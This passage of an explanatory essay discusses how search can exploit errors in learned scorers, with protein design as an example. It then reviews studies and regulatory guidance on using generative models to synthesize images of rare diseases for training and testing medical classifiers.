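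A learned scorer has many such gaps, and searching through more candidates can make the outcome worse. If the true quality of candidates follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best candidate picked by an exact scorer has an average quality of 2.5 among 100 candidates and 3.9 among 10,000. Suppose another scorer is exact except that it rates a random 1 in 1,000 candidates ten points too high. Among 100 candidates there is usually no such error, and the true quality of its pick averages 2.3. Among 10,000 there are about ten errors, so it picks one of the overrated candidates, and the average falls to 1.5.

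Protein design has produced laboratory evidence of this problem. AlphaFold is a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and scores its confidence in the prediction. Researchers have used it to design proteins by starting with a random sequence and keeping changes that raise the confidence in a desired kind of shape. In 2022, Justas Dauparas and colleagues reported that most proteins designed this way were insoluble when bacteria produced them. They kept the shapes but replaced the sequences with ones from another network, ProteinMPNN, and most of the new proteins dissolved. Many of the shapes were therefore achievable, and the fault was in the sequences, which the search had fitted to AlphaFold's score.

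A learned scorer can give poor results even when search hasn't exploited it. Bien and colleagues trained a model to generate transition states, the brief arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier in a chemical reaction. The forces on the atoms are zero there, so they added a penalty on the forces, which a learned network estimated. The share of structures that a separate quantum-chemical calculation found valid fell from 57% to 36%, and the typical energy error tripled. Forces are also zero in stable molecules, so even an exact penalty would not have distinguished them from transition states. With the anchored penalty, which used the same learned network, 60% were valid, so the form of the first penalty seems to have done more harm than the network's errors.

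The hospital would face a similar risk if it trained a network to grade the realism of generated scans. The 1,000 scans contain no 30 mm tumor, so the network's grades for tumors of that size would be extrapolations. A generator tuned to raise those grades could produce images that score well but don't resemble any real patient's scan. Radiologists could check a sample of the images after each round and add their verdicts to the grader's training data, provided they had seen enough real tumors of that size.

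## Rare clinical cases

Most radiologists have seen few patients with a disease that affects one person in 100,000, and most hospital archives contain few images of it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training*, estimate that over 300 million people worldwide have a rare disease. Yet for many rare diseases of the gut, only one image or a handful are available. Privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to pool their images, and a pooled collection would still contain far more healthy scans than diseased ones. If 5 scans in 500,000 show the disease, a classifier that labels every scan healthy is right 99.999% of the time.

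A hospital could seemingly use a generative model to make as many rare cases as it wanted, share them without sending out any patient's scan, and add them to the training data until sick and healthy cases were equally common.

### Five patients

Suppose a group of hospitals pools 500,000 scans, one per patient, and finds five cases of a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 such patients. Five is the expected number, though anything from one to nine would have been unremarkable.

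Most diseases come in several forms. If one form makes up a share $q$ of all cases, five random patients all lack it with probability $(1-q)^5$. This falls to 5% at

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

A form of the disease that none of the five patients has could still account for up to 45% of all cases, at 95% confidence. The rule of three, an approximation for large samples, would give 60% here. A form that accounts for 20% of cases is missing from about a third of random groups of five patients.

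If a generator trained on the five scans produces 5,000 new ones, the upper bound is still 45%, because nobody has examined another patient. Counting the generated images as patients would give an upper bound of 0.06%, about 750 times too low.

Sizikova and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) make the same point in their 2024 review, warning that the images a statistical generator adds "may not extend beyond the training distribution of the model". They also describe gaps in digital bodies, such as a lack of advanced breast cancer cases. Learned generators can have the same gaps.

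A generator can also underrepresent forms of a disease that were in its training data. *Flow Matching with Optimized Subclass Priors for Medical Image Augmentation* (2026) notes that a single disease label covers different subtypes and scanner settings, which biases a generator toward the most common ones. The method sorts the images under each label into clusters and gives each cluster its own starting noise. On two collections of chest X-rays and one of CT slices, this made the generated images of rare classes more realistic and more varied. If four of the five patients had one form and the fifth had another, clustering might keep the generator from underrepresenting the fifth patient's form, but it can't create a cluster for a form that no patient had.

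### What the studies found

Generated images can still be useful, because classifiers trained on them often do better on real patients. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image, added the generated images to the classifiers' training data, and tested the classifiers on real images, including some from sources that had supplied no labeled training data. The gains below are relative to the baseline score.

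- For microscope images of lymph nodes, the task was to spot breast cancer cells. Generated images combined with random color changes raised accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5%. Random color changes do much of this work without any generator, and the combination beat them by only 3.2%.
- For chest X-rays, they trained on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a California collection, and tested on 17,723 images from a different source. The average AUC over five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%.
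- For skin photographs, they cut the less common sex to at most 100 images in the training set. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, rose for three kinds of high-risk condition by 27.3% on US patients and 63.5% on Australian ones.

These are underrepresented groups of patients rather than very rare diseases. A hundred photographs is twenty times as many as the five-patient archive has, and every condition in the test was also in the training data.

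Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, trained a diffusion model on 72,053 CheXpert X-rays. For each real image, the model generated ten new ones matched to the patient's age, sex, race and findings. Adding all ten sets to the real images raised a classifier's AUC from 0.782 to 0.804 on other CheXpert patients, from 0.749 to 0.770 on a Massachusetts collection, and from 0.739 to 0.756 on patients at Emory University in Georgia. The largest gains were for findings present in under 5% of patients. Real images helped more than generated ones. A classifier trained only on real X-rays from the Massachusetts collection, about two and a half times as many as in the CheXpert training set, scored 0.784 at Emory.

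Gains were much larger in bone scintigraphy, which shows where an injected radioactive tracer collects in the body. Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, trained a GAN on scans of 9,170 patients in Vienna, 1,055 of whom had signs of bone metastases. They used its output to supplement scans from a hospital in Brescia, which covered 181 patients, 11 of them with such signs. A classifier trained on the Brescia scans alone was not much better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.44 to 0.63 at the various test sites. Adding 9,050 generated scans raised the AUC by 0.33 on average. The gain was only 0.05 for cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of protein in the heart, for which Brescia had 68 cases and the AUC was already 0.90 or more.

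Yu and colleagues worked with even less data. Their system, EndoRare, trains a diffusion model on common gut lesions and then receives one real image of a rare disease. It keeps the network's parameters frozen and searches for a list of numbers that makes the network reproduce the lesion in that image. It then combines this list with descriptions of features such as color and location to vary the result. On four rare diseases, a classifier trained with the generated images reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.708, compared with 0.612 for the best rival method.

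Five novice endoscopists also studied the generated images, and the share of juvenile polyposis cases they identified rose from 5% to 70%, and of calcifying fibrous tumors from 10% to 100%. They already recognized the other two diseases almost perfectly. I would not rely on these numbers, because the novices saw the same images in both tests and no comparison group practiced in another way. The test also seems to have had only about four images per disease, since every individual score is a multiple of 25%.

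The most recent overview, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta et al., 2026), is a systematic review of 160 studies. Adding generated images to real ones was associated with median relative gains of 4.3% in accuracy, 5.3% in sensitivity and 4.0% in AUC. For outlining organs or lesions, the median gain was 1.2%. Training on generated images alone usually gave worse results than training on real ones, with a median loss of 10.2% on the outlining task.

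Only 60 of the 160 studies had a low risk of bias, and more than 80% lacked complete information on sample size or variance, so the reviewers did not pool the results. The reported gains from generated images are also relative to the original data, so they don't show how much ordinary augmentation, such as rotating the images or changing their colors, would have helped.

### Why a classifier improves

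A gain on real patients does not by itself show that the generator supplied knowledge of the disease. It can come simply from balancing the classes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a scan $x$ shows the disease are

$$\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{disease})}{p(x\mid \text{healthy})}\times\frac{P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{healthy})}.$$

Suppose a scan is 10,000 times as likely to come from a sick patient as from a healthy one. If 1 patient in 100,000 is sick, the odds that this patient is sick are 0.1, or a probability of about 9%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold does not flag the scan. If half the training scans show the disease, the odds become 10,000 to 1 and the classifier flags it. This raises the classifier's sensitivity, but repeating the five real scans many times would have had the same effect. The classifier also gives a probability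 of 99.99% for a patient whose real chance of being sick is 9%.

Balancing the classes multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it does not change how patients rank. AUC depends only on that ranking, so an ideal classifier's AUC would stay the same. Real networks may still learn better from balanced data. The fairest control is a classifier trained on repeated copies of the real cases.

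Balancing can't explain the result of Khosravi and colleagues, because their generated images had the same mix of findings as the real ones. Their generator also trained on the same collection as the classifier, so it couldn't add information from other hospitals. The most likely explanation is regularization, which means keeping a network from fitting the random quirks of its training set. Generated variants of an X-ray make it harder for the classifier to memorize the original. Smoothing similarly helped the GAN whose samples matched a two-humped curve more closely than its 100 training points did. Ktena and colleagues also describe their diffusion models as a form of regularization.

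A generator can also borrow features from other images. EndoRare takes its lighting, camera angles and tissue backgrounds from common lesions. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) starts from a diffusion model pretrained on other images and adapts it with 20 to 50 real images of a rare class. This improved detection of the rare class in both areas tested. The borrowed information is real but describes other things, so the borrowed variation will be wrong if the rare disease varies differently.

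In the scintigraphy study, the generator added new information about the disease because it had trained on scans from 1,055 real patients in Vienna with signs of metastases. Haberl and colleagues oversampled the rarer class in every experiment, including the baseline, so class balancing probably doesn't explain the gain. The GAN passed information from Vienna to Brescia without sharing the scans. None of the three training scenarios used the Vienna scans directly, so the study does not show how much information was lost by using synthetic ones. The large gain on Australian skin photographs has a similar complication, since the diffusion model had also trained on unlabeled photographs from that source.

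### Signs on varied anatomy

The best argument for generating rare cases is that doctors often know what the disease looks like but have seen it in too few patients. Five patients will share many features by chance that have nothing to do with their disease. If there are 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as a particular scanner or a certain body shape, and each is present in half of all patients, then five random patients all agree on any one of them with probability $2\times(1/2)^5 = 1/16$. On average, they will agree on about six of the 100, and a network cannot distinguish these coincidences from signs of the disease using these patients alone.

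Placing the five lesions in hundreds of other patients' scans would break those accidental links. The review by Sizikova and colleagues cites a study in which inserting tumors into brain MRI scans improved a network's performance on real patients. As with the large tumor in the left lobe, the lesion and its surroundings have to vary independently, and somebody has to decide which features belong to the lesion. Yu and colleagues let color and location vary, but letting location vary would be a mistake for a disease that doctors recognize partly by where it appears.

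Generators also make errors that are hard to spot. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* describes networks that add false structures to an image or remove real findings from it. One cause is a training objective that rewards output for resembling a collection of images as a whole. A network can meet that objective by adding lesions about as often as they appear in the collection, whether or not the patient has one.

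Such errors are most likely in rare clinical cases. According to *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging*, rare tissue types are underrepresented in most training collections, and synthetic images of them may be unrealistic. *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* reports that its model could not reliably generate lateral spreading tumors, which grow flat along the bowel wall. A generator trained on very few cases may also copy a scanner's quirks as if they were signs of disease.

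Generated scans can also give false reassurance. Five thousand convincing scans look like a large cohort, and Ktena and colleagues warn that realistic images could make people overconfident in a system. Jin, Sinha and colleagues (2025) raise this concern more generally in *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis*. A generated scan is a model's inference, so resembling a real scan does not make it evidence in the way that coming from a patient does.

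Their argument is right about evidence, which is why 5,000 generated images do not change the 45% bound. It is a weaker objection to training on the images, because anyone can measure the benefit on real patients. They also recommend first asking whether another approach would work better, such as collecting more data or federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without moving their scans. If ten groups of hospitals with five patients each did this, the largest plausible share for an unseen form would drop from 45% to 6%.

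### A framework for rare breast cancers

*An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, July 2026) proposes rules for this situation. It is a single-author perspective without new data, so its recommendations are untested. It covers cancers with fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year and breast cancers that are rare for other reasons, such as those in men, which make up 0.5% to 1% of breast cancers.

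The framework asks developers to define a tool's intended use, validate it with methods suited to small groups, control the use of synthetic data, keep specialists in charge and monitor the tool after release. Experts would score generated cases from 1 to 5 on technical quality, biological coherence, artifacts and bias, privacy, and usefulness on real data. Biological coherence means that the image, tissue, molecular markers and disease course all fit the stated subtype, so an image that looks flawless can still lack it.

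Reviewers who score coherence can only compare a case with what medicine already knows. They might reject a correct image of an undescribed form of a disease, and they can't notice that such a form is missing.

Alshreef would allow generated cases for training and stress tests but not in any test set used to support claims about clinical performance. If no other hospital has enough patients for a separate test, Alshreef suggests testing on later patients from the same hospital, leaving out one hospital at a time, or running the tool silently alongside normal care. Alshreef also warns against pooling several rare subtypes and reporting only the overall result, since good results on one can hide failure on another.

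### How to judge a generated cohort

The strongest check is whether the generated images help with real patients from hospitals whose data did not train the generator. Khosravi and colleagues showed why this separation matters by adding generated CheXpert images to a classifier's training set of Massachusetts X-rays. The classifier's AUC rose by 0.070 on the CheXpert images used to train the generator, but by only 0.043 on images of other CheXpert patients.

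Haberl and colleagues tested their classifiers on 7,472 scans from four groups of patients. In one group, patients whose scans the classifier had flagged for metastases later died at 3.8 times the rate of the others. That group came from the same Vienna hospital as the generator's training data, though from later years, and the authors advise more caution with its results.

This kind of check is hard to do for very rare diseases. If three of the five patients are used for training and the classifier detects the other two, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 22%. Even detecting five out of five would only support a sensitivity above 55%. To show that sensitivity is above 90%, the classifier would have to detect 29 out of 29 real cases. At 1 case in 100,000, collecting that many would take about 2.9 million scans.

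Expert review takes less effort but gives weaker evidence. Haberl and colleagues showed four physicians real and generated scans, and the physicians were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. As with the simulated PET scans, this does not show that the two sets match. The polyp study has a further problem, because its researchers manually removed generated images without a polyp before drawing the sample that readers judged. In a more useful test by Ktena and colleagues, three dermatologists found only half of 488 generated skin photographs good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis was correct for 56% of the generated images, close to the 54% that other dermatologists had achieved on real photographs of the same conditions.

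Another weakness of experts is that they may have seen only a few cases of a rare disease. They would probably notice a deformed foot, which revealed that some of the bone scans were generated. But, as with the caracals, they could easily miss that a certain kind of lesion appears too often or never.

The third check is for copies, which would add nothing to the training data and could compromise a patient's privacy. A generator trained on five scans is especially likely to copy them, because copying starts earlier with small data sets. Haberl and colleagues compared every generated scan with the training scans pixel by pixel, then compared extracted features to catch shifted copies, and found no exact copies. They acknowledge that an image assembled from parts of several patients' scans might still reveal something about those patients, and that no method can rule this out. Yu and colleagues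 found that a rival method, which retrains the generator on the rare image, produced much less varied output than their own (0.214 against 0.489 on a measure of visual difference), which they considered consistent with copying.

### Why a synthetic test set needs stricter proof

Bad test images are harder to notice than bad training images, which usually make the classifier do worse on real patients. Bad test images distort the measurement itself, so the result may look excellent. Sizikova and colleagues therefore say that synthetic test data must meet stricter requirements than synthetic training data and must represent the patients the device is meant for.

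Khosravi and colleagues varied how strongly their generator emphasized the requested findings, a setting called the guidance scale. The table gives AUCs for two classifiers, one trained on real X-rays and one on images made with strong guidance.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on real X-rays | Tested on strongly guided images |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.805 | 0.925 |
| Strongly guided images | 0.698 | 0.984 |

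A hospital with only the test set generated with strong guidance would choose the wrong classifier and believe that it was nearly perfect, because strong guidance exaggerates the signs of disease and makes them easy to find. The test set generated without guidance gave results much closer to those on real X-rays, with an AUC of 0.791 for the classifier trained on real X-rays. But finding out which generated test set to trust required real X-rays, and there may be too few of them for a very rare disease.

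Regulators consider a model's context of use, the FDA's term for its specific role and scope and how its output will help answer a particular question. Sizikova and colleagues explain that the required validation depends on this context, on how much the model influences the regulatory decision, and on how a wrong decision would affect patients. The more prominent the synthetic data are in an application, the stronger the evidence has to be.

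For a diagnostic device that used synthetic images only in training, a company might show that the images match real ones in specific features and improve performance on real data. The main evidence of safety and effectiveness would still come from a robust test set of real patients. The company would face a much harder task if it wanted to replace some of those patients with generated ones.

Much of the FDA's newer guidance on AI is unfinished. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, contains nonbinding recommendations and is marked as not for implementation. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned device guidance. In August 2026 the agency also asked for comments on a competency-based approach to devices that use generative AI (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). That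 proposal concerns devices that generate content, not whether generated patients can serve as evidence.
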